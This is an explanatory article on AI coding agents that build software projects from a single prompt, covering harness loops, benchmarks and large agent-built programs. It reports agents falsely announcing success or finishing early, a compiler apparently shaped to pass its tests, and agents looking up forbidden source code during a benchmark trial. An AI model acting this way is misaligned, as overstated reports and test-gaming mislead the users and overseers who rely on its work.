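# AI coding agents that build whole software projects from one prompt: what they can do, where they fail, and how their output is checked

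## What is a coding agent, and what does it do with a single prompt?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software by operating a computer. The user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, called a prompt. The model then reads and writes files, runs commands, and reads their output, continuing without human input at each step until it treats the job as done. A one-pass build is a whole project that an agent produces from one prompt with no human correction before delivery, even if the agent takes thousands of steps. As of late 2026, the best agents build many small and medium programs this way.

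Most of the vocabulary around these tools is older than language models. Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder that holds the code together with its tests, settings and history of changes. A test is a short piece of code that runs another piece of code and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might enter expenses of 5 and 7 and check that the total is 12. A programmer who wants to change a shared repository opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the proposed change line by line. If they approve, somebody merges the change, which adds it to the shared code. Nearly all projects also download code that outsiders wrote, for tasks such as drawing charts or reading dates. Each such piece is called a dependency, and its bugs can affect the project that relies on it.

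### From finishing a line to working for days

The first AI tools that many programmers used, such as GitHub Copilot, completed the line or function that a person was typing. The person still ran the code and read the errors. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, followed in 2023. The larger change came in 2025, when companies let models operate the computer directly. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining vibe coding*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Code differed from earlier assistants by combining access to files with the ability to run shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025, and Google released Gemini CLI the same year. When OpenAI added a version of Codex that ran on its own servers in May 2025, most tasks took between one and thirty minutes. According to its product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model on sale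 in November 2026, can work for days on loosely defined engineering problems, using hundreds of subagents (agents that the main one starts to handle parts of a job) and sometimes more than a thousand. That description is based on the vendor's own tests, but agents are clearly moving toward longer jobs.

The market has changed quickly too. Claude Code and Codex remain the flagship agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Codex has shared a desktop application with ChatGPT since July 2026. Google's *An important update* (2026) told individual users that Gemini CLI would stop serving them on June 18 and pointed them to its successor, Antigravity CLI, because, it said, they now needed several agents working together. Businesses with a licence could keep using Gemini CLI. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor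 Acquisition* (2026). Hosted builders such as Replit, Lovable and Vercel's v0 run in a browser and handle everything up to the live website. Rijo points out that a local tool leaves a repository that someone can inspect, while a hosted builder often leaves only a running service.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it is called the harness, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the models inside them have their own names and change every few months. A test score therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* keeps a separate set of comparisons for harnesses.

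*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder's name and, finally, the user's prompt. Software then converts this text into tokens, which are numbers representing words or parts of words, and the model generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command and return the output". If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

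Claude Code has a small set of built-in tools. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, they let the model read, edit and create files, search them by name or content, run shell commands, look things up on the web and start subagents. Shell commands are the most important of these because they let the model install dependencies, run the tests and start the finished program. If a permission rule blocks a command, the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's output and usually tries another approach or reports that it is stuck.

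In Anthropic's example, a user asks the model to fix some failing tests. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports that all three pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns. Bolin would call the whole exchange one turn, because OpenAI counts everything from the user's message to the final answer as a single turn. A turn count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's definition it uses.

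The basic loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing in it tests whether the work is complete. In Anthropic's kit for developers, a run that ends this way is labeled "success", while other labels mark runs that hit a cap on turns or spending or stopped because of an error. "Success" therefore means only that the model stopped on its own, and the program may not work. Developers can add their own check that runs when the agent finishes. They can also set the caps, which are off by default. Anthropic considers running without caps fine for a well-scoped task but warns that an open-ended request, such as one to improve a whole codebase, can run for a long time.

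### How much the model can see at once

The harness sends the whole text each time because the model keeps no memory between calls. The context window is the limit on the combined length of what the model reads and writes in a single call. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with roughly 500 pages. Claude Code's current models can take a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages. Agents fill the window quickly because every file they open and every line a command prints stays in it.

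Repetition also costs money. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens, the model takes in *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* tokens over the session, which is *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. With 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 20.1 million. Bolin explains how OpenAI avoids most of this work. Each new text begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can store the computation for the old part and do the full computation only for the new part. The amount of computation then grows roughly linearly. If the model or the list of tools changes partway through, the stored computation can't be reused and the work has to start over. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million for tokens whose computation is already stored. Input for the session above would cost about $160 without storage and around $6 with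 it.

When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. Codex uses a condensed list that includes an encrypted item, which holds the model's understanding of the earlier conversation in a form users cannot read. Claude Code writes a summary. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, it then re-reads up to five of the files the agent has handled, choosing the most recently changed, but restores only the name and location of any file above 5,000 tokens.

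Anthropic says that Claude Code's summary of a conversation keeps the user's requests but may drop detailed instructions from early on. This matters more for a one-pass build than for a chat, because the earliest instruction is the prompt and the user doesn't repeat it later. Minor requirements deep in a long list are most at risk. The usual remedy is to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file that the harness includes with every request. Subagents also help, because each works in its own context window and returns only its conclusions, which keeps most of what it read out of the main conversation.

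### A small project from prompt to delivery

For example, someone might open a coding agent in an empty folder and type, "Build a command-line expense tracker in Python that records what I spend and shows monthly totals by category." People operate a command-line program by typing, without windows or buttons.

The model's first reply is a tool call that lists the folder's contents and checks the Python version. The folder is empty and Python is installed. The next reply contains a plan for three files: the program, its tests and a page of instructions. In making that plan, the agent has already decided several things that the prompt left open.

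| Left open by the prompt | What the agent chose | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records live | A database file in the user's home folder | Someone who wanted to open them in a spreadsheet |
| Currency | A single one, without a name | Anyone who travels |
| The meaning of "monthly" | Calendar months | Someone who budgets from payday to payday |
| Categories | Any word the user types | Someone who now has separate totals for "food" and "Food" |
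| Correcting mistakes | No command to edit or delete an entry | Anyone who types 500 for 50 |
| Dependencies | None beyond Python itself | Someone who hoped for charts |

The agent writes the files and runs its eight tests. Seven pass, but in the eighth, an expense of 19.99 comes back as 19.98. The program stores money in whole cents, so it multiplies the amount by 100. Because computers hold most decimal fractions only approximately, the product comes out as 1998.9999999999998, and Python cuts off everything after the decimal point, leaving 1998 cents. The harness adds the failure report to the text, and the model's next reply switches the program to exact decimal arithmetic. All eight tests pass on the second run.

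The repair requires a seventh decision, which is how to handle an amount like 4.999 that isn't a whole number of cents. Exact arithmetic accepts it, and the agent makes the program round it to 5.00. A bookkeeper might prefer an error message, and no test covers this case.

Before finishing, the agent tries the program as a user would. It enters a coffee purchase, prints the month's totals, and deletes the test entry from the database. Then it reports that the tracker is ready and all eight tests pass, and explains how to add an expense and where the records are stored. All of this is true, but the report mentions neither the agent's guess about what the user meant by a month nor the rounding. The tests could catch an arithmetic error but not a wrong guess about the month, because the agent based both the tests and the program on the same interpretation of the user's sentence.

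### Three kinds of single prompt

How many such guesses the agent has to make depends on what the user provides. "A single prompt" can mean a sentence, as above, a requirements document of many pages, or an existing program with an instruction to make another that behaves the same.

The benchmark *Zero2Repo* (2026) uses the most formal kind of document, a public specification that states what the software must do. A specification for the expense tracker could answer the payday question in one line. Each task also includes a computing environment with the necessary tools and dependencies installed, and a set of hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent cannot see while it works. The agent starts from an empty folder and has a fixed amount of time. It gets no finished version to compare with and no feedback on its progress, and at the end the project either passes or fails.

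A requirements document can also give away much of the design. For the evaluation of *Repo0* (2026), a system that generates repositories from high-level requirements, two software engineers rewrote the task descriptions of an earlier benchmark. They kept what the software had to do and removed hints about file layout, architecture and function interfaces. The targets were six well-known Python libraries, renamed to make it harder for a model to rely on its memory of the originals; pandas, for instance, became TableKit. An agent given the rewritten description has to work out structure that the fuller version provided, though both tasks would count as building from a requirements document.

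When an agent is asked to copy an existing program, the original determines almost all of the required behaviour. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, given only the documentation and a compiled binary, which a machine can run but people cannot readily read. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions, which require the agent to write new code that behaves identically and to work out that behaviour by running the original. The agent may not look up the source code, even if the model recognises the program, or write new code that simply calls the old binary. An automated judge disqualifies entries that do either. If the program were an expense tracker, the agent could find out how it handles an amount like 4.999 by entering one, but it would have to think of trying that input.

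Hidden tests check a program against a known right answer, which can come from a detailed document or a working original. After a one-sentence request, only the user can say whether the result is what they wanted. A high score on *ProgramBench* or *Zero2Repo* is therefore good evidence that an agent can meet requirements somebody has already defined, but much weaker evidence that it can build the expense tracker a user has in mind.

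### Vibe coding, and code that someone answers for

The user of a coding agent may or may not read the code it writes. In a February 2025 post, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, used the term "vibe coding" for working without reading it, so that one could "forget that the code even exists". He described accepting every change without looking at it, pasting error messages back to the model with no comment, and letting the program grow beyond his understanding. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Rijo notes that most people who took up the phrase dropped that qualification. By November 2025, the Collins dictionary had made "vibe coding" its word of the year.

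Within weeks, Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying the term to any programming with AI. Willison, a software developer who writes widely about these tools, reserves it for "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes" (an LLM is a large language model). If a person has reviewed the code, tested it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else, he calls the work software development, even if an LLM wrote the code. Rijo makes the same distinction and says that supervised work roughly becomes vibe coding when the user sets the tool to accept every change automatically and turns off planning and permission prompts.

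Vibe coding is therefore different from building a project in one pass. The owner of the expense tracker can read its code and ask for changes, or never open the file, and a vibe coder may well send a hundred prompts. Willison thinks the decision to read the code should depend on who could get hurt if it is wrong, and he is relaxed about vibe coding a personal tool that involves no secrets or money.

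By May 2026 Willison was less sure of the boundary between vibe coding and agentic engineering. In Willison (2026), *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admits that as the agents became more reliable, he stopped reviewing every line, even in production code. He compares this with relying on another team in a large company. Developers who use another team's image-resizing service don't read all its code. They read the documentation and look inside only when something breaks. Willison acknowledges a weakness in the comparison: unlike Claude Code, the other team has a reputation to lose and can answer for a failure. Each unread change that turns out well also makes it easier to trust the next one, perhaps at the wrong moment.

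Willison is describing only his own habits, and he is an unusually experienced programmer. Still, if vibe coding means using code that nobody has read in full, some of his professional work now counts, although he tests it and takes responsibility for it. He has also changed what he looks for in other people's projects. A long history of changes, a good instruction page and thorough tests used to suggest that somebody had taken care, but an agent can now produce all of them in half an hour, so he would rather know that a person has used the program every day for two weeks.

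## How much of a project can an agent build in one pass?

The best agents of late 2026 can usually build a small library or command-line tool from a precise specification in one pass, for a few dollars. One agent rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours. Web applications that agents build from a one-page description mostly work but tend to have some broken features.

These results come from benchmarks, whose design can affect scores more than the choice of model does. In the first half of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completely rebuilt none of the 200 programs in one test but led the ranking of a very similar test with a score of 56%. A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was given, how long it could work and how much of the result had to be correct.

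### A full specification and a two-hour limit

The specification in *Zero2Repo*, a benchmark from October 2026, consists of a requirements document and an interface contract. The contract lists the names of functions and commands, the arguments they take and the errors they must raise, so that the hidden tests can call the program. The agent decides everything else, including how to divide the code into files.

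One task is to write a parser for TOML, a format for settings files. Under the requirements document, callers can supply their own number converter to avoid the kind of rounding error that threw the expense tracker off by a cent, and the contract names the option that accepts the converter. A hidden test supplies Python's exact decimal type and checks that 0.1 arrives unchanged. Whole numbers must bypass the converter. There is also a rule that hardly anyone would think to include when asking for a program: if the converter returns a list, the parser must raise a general value error rather than the error it uses for invalid TOML.

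The 17 tasks come from real open-source projects but use new names. For example, Click, a Python toolkit for making command-line programs, became Optlyn. Nine tasks use Python, and the others use TypeScript, Go, C, C++ or Zig. The tasks include a parser for web addresses, a client that handles large files for the version-control program Git, and a navigation filter, which estimates a moving object's position from imperfect sensor readings. Each project has 80 to 585 hidden tests.

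The agent has two hours to turn an empty folder into a finished project. It works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and can't reach GitHub and similar sites, where the original code is public. It may write and run any number of its own tests. When it considers the project complete, it submits it by writing a one-line file. The benchmark's software then copies the folder into a fresh container without a network connection and runs the hidden tests. It doesn't install or build anything first, so a project that relies on something the agent left outside the folder will fail. A task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes.

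The team tested 18 configurations, each consisting of a model in a harness. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best, solving 15 of the 17 tasks. Its run of all 17 took 4 hours and 13 minutes and cost $80.57, or about 15 minutes and just under $5 per task. It failed two of the 507 tests for the parser for YAML, another settings format, and 12 of the 320 for the navigation filter, which no configuration solved. The two weakest models solved one task each. Across all 306 runs the success rate was 44%, though most of the submissions that failed the hidden tests were near misses.

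Spending more did not reliably produce more working projects. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, solved 14 tasks for $195.69, the highest total cost. GPT-6 Sol in Codex solved nine for $16.48, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved seven for $3.36. DeepSeek cost only about 50 cents per solved task, but its user would have 17 projects that look finished and no hidden tests to show which seven work.

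Older benchmarks gave the agent a smaller share of the work or checked it differently. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) also started from an empty folder, with 104 human-written specifications. It covered only Python, and according to *Zero2Repo*, the evaluators restored the original project's packaging and tests before scoring, so the agent wasn't responsible for the whole project. *ProjDevBench* combined automatic tests with a code review by a language model and reported an average of 4.81 million tokens per problem. GPT-6 Astra in Codex needed about 1.5 million per *Zero2Repo* task, but the tasks are too different for this to show that agents have come to use tokens more efficiently.

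### The same model in a different harness

*Zero2Repo* tested four of its models in two harnesses each, and the number of tasks a model solved differed by up to three between them. The table also gives the average share of hidden tests passed, calculated from the published percentages for each task.

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved (of 17) | Average share of hidden tests passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
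| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 99.8% | $81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 99.7% | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 99.6% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 99.5% | $178 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 99.3% | $59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | 99.1% | $71 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 91.2% | $16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | 93.9% | $15 |

For the three strongest models, the harness changed the share of tests passed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Under all-or-nothing scoring, these small differences decided whether some tasks counted as passed. GPT-6 Sol passed a larger average share of tests in OpenCode, but it got three more projects exactly right in Codex. The Git client lowered its Codex average, because it passed only 30% of that project's tests there, compared with 96% in OpenCode.

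The gap for GPT-6 Astra could also be luck. It solved four tasks only in Codex and one only in OpenCode. If the two harnesses were equally good, and each of these five tasks was equally likely to be solved only in one or only in the other, a split of four to one or wider would happen three times in eight. Each configuration attempted each task only once, and the benchmark's team says the pairs are not a controlled comparison.

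Better evidence that the harness matters comes from a different kind of task. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents change existing repositories. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the largest model scored 50.5% in a plain harness that offers only a terminal, and 54.7% in Codex. The smallest scored 37.4% and 52.1%. The gap between the two models was therefore 13.1 points in the plain harness but only 2.6 in Codex, so a comparison of models that ignores the harness can be badly misleading.

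The GPT models in both studies worked best in their own company's harness, but Opus 5.5 solved three more tasks in OpenCode than in Anthropic's Claude Code, though that result also comes from single runs.

### Rebuilding a program by watching it run

The 200 programs agents must rebuild in *ProgramBench* range from small utilities to the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter, and the audio and video converter FFmpeg. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. File permissions stop the agent from reading the binary. The agent also has no internet access, because in a trial with access some agents looked up the source code. It can write the new version in any programming language but must include a script that turns the code into a working program.

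Another agent, which could read the original source, wrote the hidden tests. It ran the original program on different inputs, recorded the outputs, and kept adding tests to cover code that earlier ones had missed. The median program had 770 tests, and a rebuilt version has to pass them all. Even a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 770 less than half the time, if the tests were independent.

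In May 2026, nine models each tried to rebuild all 200 programs, and none fully succeeded on any of them. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. It cost an average of $3.81 per program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $27.09 and reached 95% on fewer programs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since then, so these scores don't describe today's agents.

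Even the May attempts that passed at least 75% of their tests were much smaller than the originals. Their median was 1,173 lines of code in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the corresponding originals. Some of the reduction may be because the code was harmlessly more compact, and some may be because the agent never found rarely used behaviour.

At almost the same time, a second benchmark produced much more encouraging results. The research organisation Epoch AI developed *MirrorCode* with METR, a group that measures what AI agents can do. It consists of 25 command-line programs from areas such as cryptography, data compression and bioinformatics. As in *ProgramBench*, the agent can read the documentation and run the original program but can't see its code. But in *MirrorCode* the agent also gets many of the tests and a tool that scores its work against them on request.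 According to Epoch AI, 34% of the tests on average stay hidden so that an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a list. The output of the agent's program has to match the original's exactly.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. The benchmark requires every test to pass, so gotree remained unsolved, though someone using the toolkit would probably never notice the difference.

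In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Opus 4.7 first, with a score of 56%. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30% and managed simpler programs such as a calendar utility, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. No model could complete the most complex programs. The 19-day run in that headline was on one of the largest programs and cost $2,600, with no human intervention.

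Newer models are not always cheaper for this work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 for the same tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Epoch AI has since made its public leaderboard harder. It now uses only the 15 medium and large programs. The agent has to rebuild each one twice, usually once in Go and once in Ada, a language with far less public code for a model to learn from. It gets three attempts at each version, each limited to 10 billion tokens and seven days. Scores on this leaderboard can't be compared with the 56% from June, and the 19-day run would exceed the seven-day limit.

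### Why two similar tests disagreed

Opus 4.7 scored 0% on *ProgramBench* in May and 56% on *MirrorCode* in June. Both require a program to pass every test, so strict scoring can't explain the difference. The benchmarks differ in most other respects.

| | *ProgramBench*, May 2026 | *MirrorCode*, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, up to 2.7 million lines | 25, prepared individually |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two thirds |
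| Time limit per attempt | 6 hours | None |
| Other limit | 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, with a different budget for the largest programs |
| Programming language | The agent's choice | Set by the task |

The size of the programs explains part of the gap. FFmpeg, for example, is too large to expect a model to reproduce in six hours. But some programs in *ProgramBench* have only a few hundred lines, and none of the nine models reproduced those perfectly either.

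The time limit does not explain most of the *ProgramBench* results, even though the gotree run took more than twice as long as the benchmark would have allowed. In 98.1% of the *ProgramBench* runs, the agent stopped of its own accord, usually with time left, so more hours would not have helped. GPT 5.4 typically issued just 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one go.

Visible tests are probably the most important difference, partly because they give an agent a use for a larger budget. Each failed test identifies a specific behaviour to fix, and any remaining failures show that the work is unfinished. Without tests, the agent has to come up with every unusual input itself and has no external sign of how much is missing. Epoch AI's first announcement of *MirrorCode*, reproduced in the newsletter *Links for 2026-04-12* (Axis of Ordinary, 2026), fits this explanation. It reported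 that agents were still making progress on the harder programs when they reached their token limits, unlike an agent that quits after 17 commands. Epoch AI thought that with more tokens, Opus 4.6 might rebuild Pkl, a language for writing configuration files.

Critics also dispute whether the *ProgramBench* tests were fair. *ProgramBench* reports a check of all 200 programs that found no test using an option missing from the documentation. Critics say the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, called two subcommands that the agent's documentation didn't mention. If they are right, no agent could have been expected to solve that program, because a single undiscoverable behaviour is enough to fail it. That would make the 0% result less informative about the models, though the example covers only one of the 200 programs.

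The two benchmarks differ in all these ways at once, so it's impossible to tell from their scores how much each difference contributed. They correspond to different situations in practice. A company that wants to replace an old program may well have tests for it, or years of recorded inputs and outputs that could serve as tests. Its situation is then closer to the one in *MirrorCode*, and it can expect a better result if it gives the agent those tests.

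Benchmark tasks are also getting longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, from September 2026, allows 20 hours per task and gives each model five tries. One of its 34 tasks is to rewrite Git in the language Zig. Many of the others, such as training a model to forecast the weather, are not software projects in the usual sense, so the overall score is a weak measure of how well agents build projects in one pass.

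### Web applications from one page

Most people who want software don't have a 500-test specification or an old program to copy. *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), from the model evaluation company Vals AI, comes closer to their situation. It gives the agent a plain-language description of a web application, less than a page long. The description specifies what users should be able to do and leaves the choice of technology to the agent.

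One of these applications, Zeeter, is a small social network. Users can sign up, post short messages called Zeets, follow each other, and like or comment on posts. They can also delete their own posts, search, and find new people on an explore page. To build it, the agent gets a terminal, a browser, and test versions of the services a real site would use, including a database, payments and email. It can work for up to five hours or 1,000 turns. The application it delivers has to start and run as a website.

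A second AI agent then tests the site in a browser, clicking and typing as a visitor would. Each application has 20 to 60 tests, each with several steps, such as logging in, opening the profile page and changing a setting. A test fails if any step fails. Unlike the all-or-nothing benchmarks, this one gives partial credit. An application's score is the share of tests it passes, and a model's score is the average over all its applications.

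On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.52%, taking about 41 minutes and $22.13 per application. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.48% for $3.23, about a seventh of the cost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.64% for 58 cents, and Muse Ember scored 63.96% for five cents in under three minutes. All these models ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so they are easier to compare than the configurations in *Zero2Repo*.

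In an application with 40 tests, a score of 83.52% would mean six or seven failures. These might be in a rarely used filter or in the login page, and the average doesn't distinguish between the two. Vals AI says that no model consistently produces applications that pass every test. The result is therefore a first version, and someone still needs to try every feature.

Progress has been fast. Earlier in 2026, *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues) reported a best score of 58% on the benchmark's 100 applications. Scoring has since become stricter: until November 23, an application passed a test if 90% of the steps worked, and now every step must work. When Vals AI applied the new rules to applications the models had already built, all the scores fell. The stricter rules therefore can't explain the rise in scores since the paper, and if anything they make it look smaller.

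The grader is a browser agent run by a model, and it can make mistakes. A second model now checks each failure against screenshots and other records before it counts, so coding agents are less likely to lose points wrongly. Passes get no such check. If the grader overlooks a broken feature, the mistake stays in the score, so scores are probably slightly too high.

### Do the models remember the originals?

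Most of these benchmarks use open-source programs whose code was very likely in the models' training data, so an agent that rebuilds Click may partly be recalling it. Renaming the project removes an obvious clue, but *Zero2Repo* acknowledges that a model can still recognise the project from its description.

That team chose its first 11 projects because they were famous, and it expects agents to do worse on code they haven't seen. The results are consistent with this. Across the 18 configurations, agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts (51%) at the first 11 projects and 34 of 108 (31%) at the six added later. But the later projects may simply be harder. Every configuration failed on one of them, the navigation filter, and without it the rate for the later projects is 38%. Agents can also fail on famous projects, since only two configurations rebuilt Click.

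*ProgramBench* tested this more directly by making the models write each program in a different language from the original, so that they couldn't just reproduce memorised code. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each did 4.2% better, and the rest barely changed. The paper suggests that the rule may have pushed some models toward a language they handle better, since the share of programs in Python rose from 36% to 51%. The results therefore combine the effect of blocking memorised code with the effect of changing language. The experiment also can't rule out that a model remembers the original and translates it, which would still be much easier than working out the design from scratch.

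Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memory did not dominate the results but may have contributed. That seems fair, because success would have matched the signs of memorisation much more closely if recall explained most of the results. But the screen can miss some memorisation, since a model may remember how a program is organised without being able to recite its code.

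Scores for famous libraries probably overstate what an agent will achieve on software that doesn't closely resemble anything public, such as a tool built around one company's unusual way of working. This matters less to someone who needs another expense tracker, because thousands are already public and the user loses nothing if the model borrows from them.

### How far the results carry over to a short request

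A short request leaves the agent more to work out, and there is some evidence that this lowers the quality of the result. GPT-6 Astra passed more than 99% of the hidden tests in *Zero2Repo* with either harness, but it passed 77.5% on *Vibe Code Bench*, where the request was one page long.

The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in more than the length of their instructions. A web application has many parts that must work together, and one browser test can involve logging in, saving something and finding it again, while a test of a TOML parser may check a single value. This difference must account for part of the 22-point gap. Even a one-page description is more than most people would write. Vals AI aimed for descriptions longer than a typical vibe-coding prompt but much shorter than a full requirements document, and clear enough for independent developers to pass every test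 without asking questions.

Adding detail is the obvious remedy, but an exact specification is hard to write even with a finished program to consult. For *Zero2Repo*, language models drafted each task's documents and tests from a finished program, so any question about its behaviour could be answered by checking it. In each round of review, a strong agent attempted the task, and reviewers looked for places where the tests and the specification disagreed. One test suite, for instance, accepted programs that broke a written rule. Only one of the first 11 tasks passed in a single round, and Click needed four. The team then spent another hour or two inspecting each task by hand. A person with a new idea has no finished program to check against, and may not discover what the description left out until the agent has built the program.

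## How were the largest machine-written programs made?

In the first half of 2026, teams of coding agents wrote several programs ranging from 100,000 to more than a million lines. People wrote almost none of that code, but they designed the harnesses, chose the checks and changed the setup when the agents went wrong.

The people who ran four of these projects have described them in detail. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic, and Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a web browser from Cursor. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* (2026) covers an internal product at OpenAI. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) covers the translation of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust.

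| | C compiler | Browser | OpenAI product | Bun translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100,000 | Over 1 million | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week for the main run | Five months | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | Not given | About 64 at peak |
| Cost of the models | Just under $20,000 | Not given | Not given | About $165,000 |
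| People in charge | One researcher | One engineer | Three engineers, later seven | One engineer |
| Main check | Compiler test suites and an older compiler | Web standards and screenshots | Agent-written tests and daily users | Bun's existing test suite |

### A C compiler with an older one to check it

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Carlini wanted a compiler for the language C that could compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. He had given the same task to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler still couldn't compile any large real program. In early 2026 he tried again with 16 copies of Opus 4.6.

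The harness was a loop a few lines long that started a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ended, nearly 2,000 times in total. No agent was in charge. Each worked on its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, sent back the result and deleted its task file.

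Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He collected good compiler test suites, wrote scripts for building open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make a new kind of mistake. To suit the model, he had the tests print only a few lines and put the rest in a searchable log. Agents tended to spend hours rerunning tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something. Samples differed between agents and together covered all the tests.

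This division of labour worked as long as there were many separate failures to fix. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then introduced a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was somewhere in the remainder, and further rounds could narrow it down. Different agents could then look for different bugs. The method depended on a person's idea and on a finished compiler that could already compile the kernel.

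The compiler can build Linux for three families of processors, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but the fixes often broke something else.

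In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the C compiler Clang, compares the code to a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. He calls it a real milestone but sees nothing novel in it. Several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than compiling C programs in general, and he thinks the project's reported bugs confirm that it handles code outside its test suite poorly.

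Lattner also questions Carlini's description of the compiler as a "clean-room" implementation, meaning one written without access to existing code. The agents had no internet connection, but the model had almost certainly learned from GCC and similar compilers in training. Some observers also found passages in the compiler that closely resembled existing files.

### A browser built by hundreds of agents

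Lin's browser, FastRender, began as a side project. He asked one agent for a plan and kept telling it to continue, but it lost track of the task and repeatedly announced success. He then tried several ways of dividing the work among agents, which he describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

| Way of dividing the work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in one shared file, which they must lock before changing | Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them worked at the pace of one to three |
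| The same file without locks, where a change fails if another agent got there first | Less waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes and left the hard problems alone |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers, and a judge that decides whether to go on | Better coordination, but the whole group waited for the slowest worker |
| One lead agent that plans and supervises continuously | It had too many duties, started doing the work itself and declared the job finished too early |
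| A tree of planners with workers below them | Lin kept this design |

In the final design, the top planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository and sends back a report that includes any doubts or departures from the plan. Workers don't communicate with each other. Lin tried an agent that checked all changes before merging them, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

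Claiming tasks through files worked for Carlini's 16 agents but failed for Lin's 20. This is probably because each of Carlini's agents claimed a single task and Git resolved any conflict, whereas Lin's agents all needed the same file. The compiler's failing tests also gave Carlini's agents a ready list of problems to solve. The browser had no comparable list, so planners decided what to do next.

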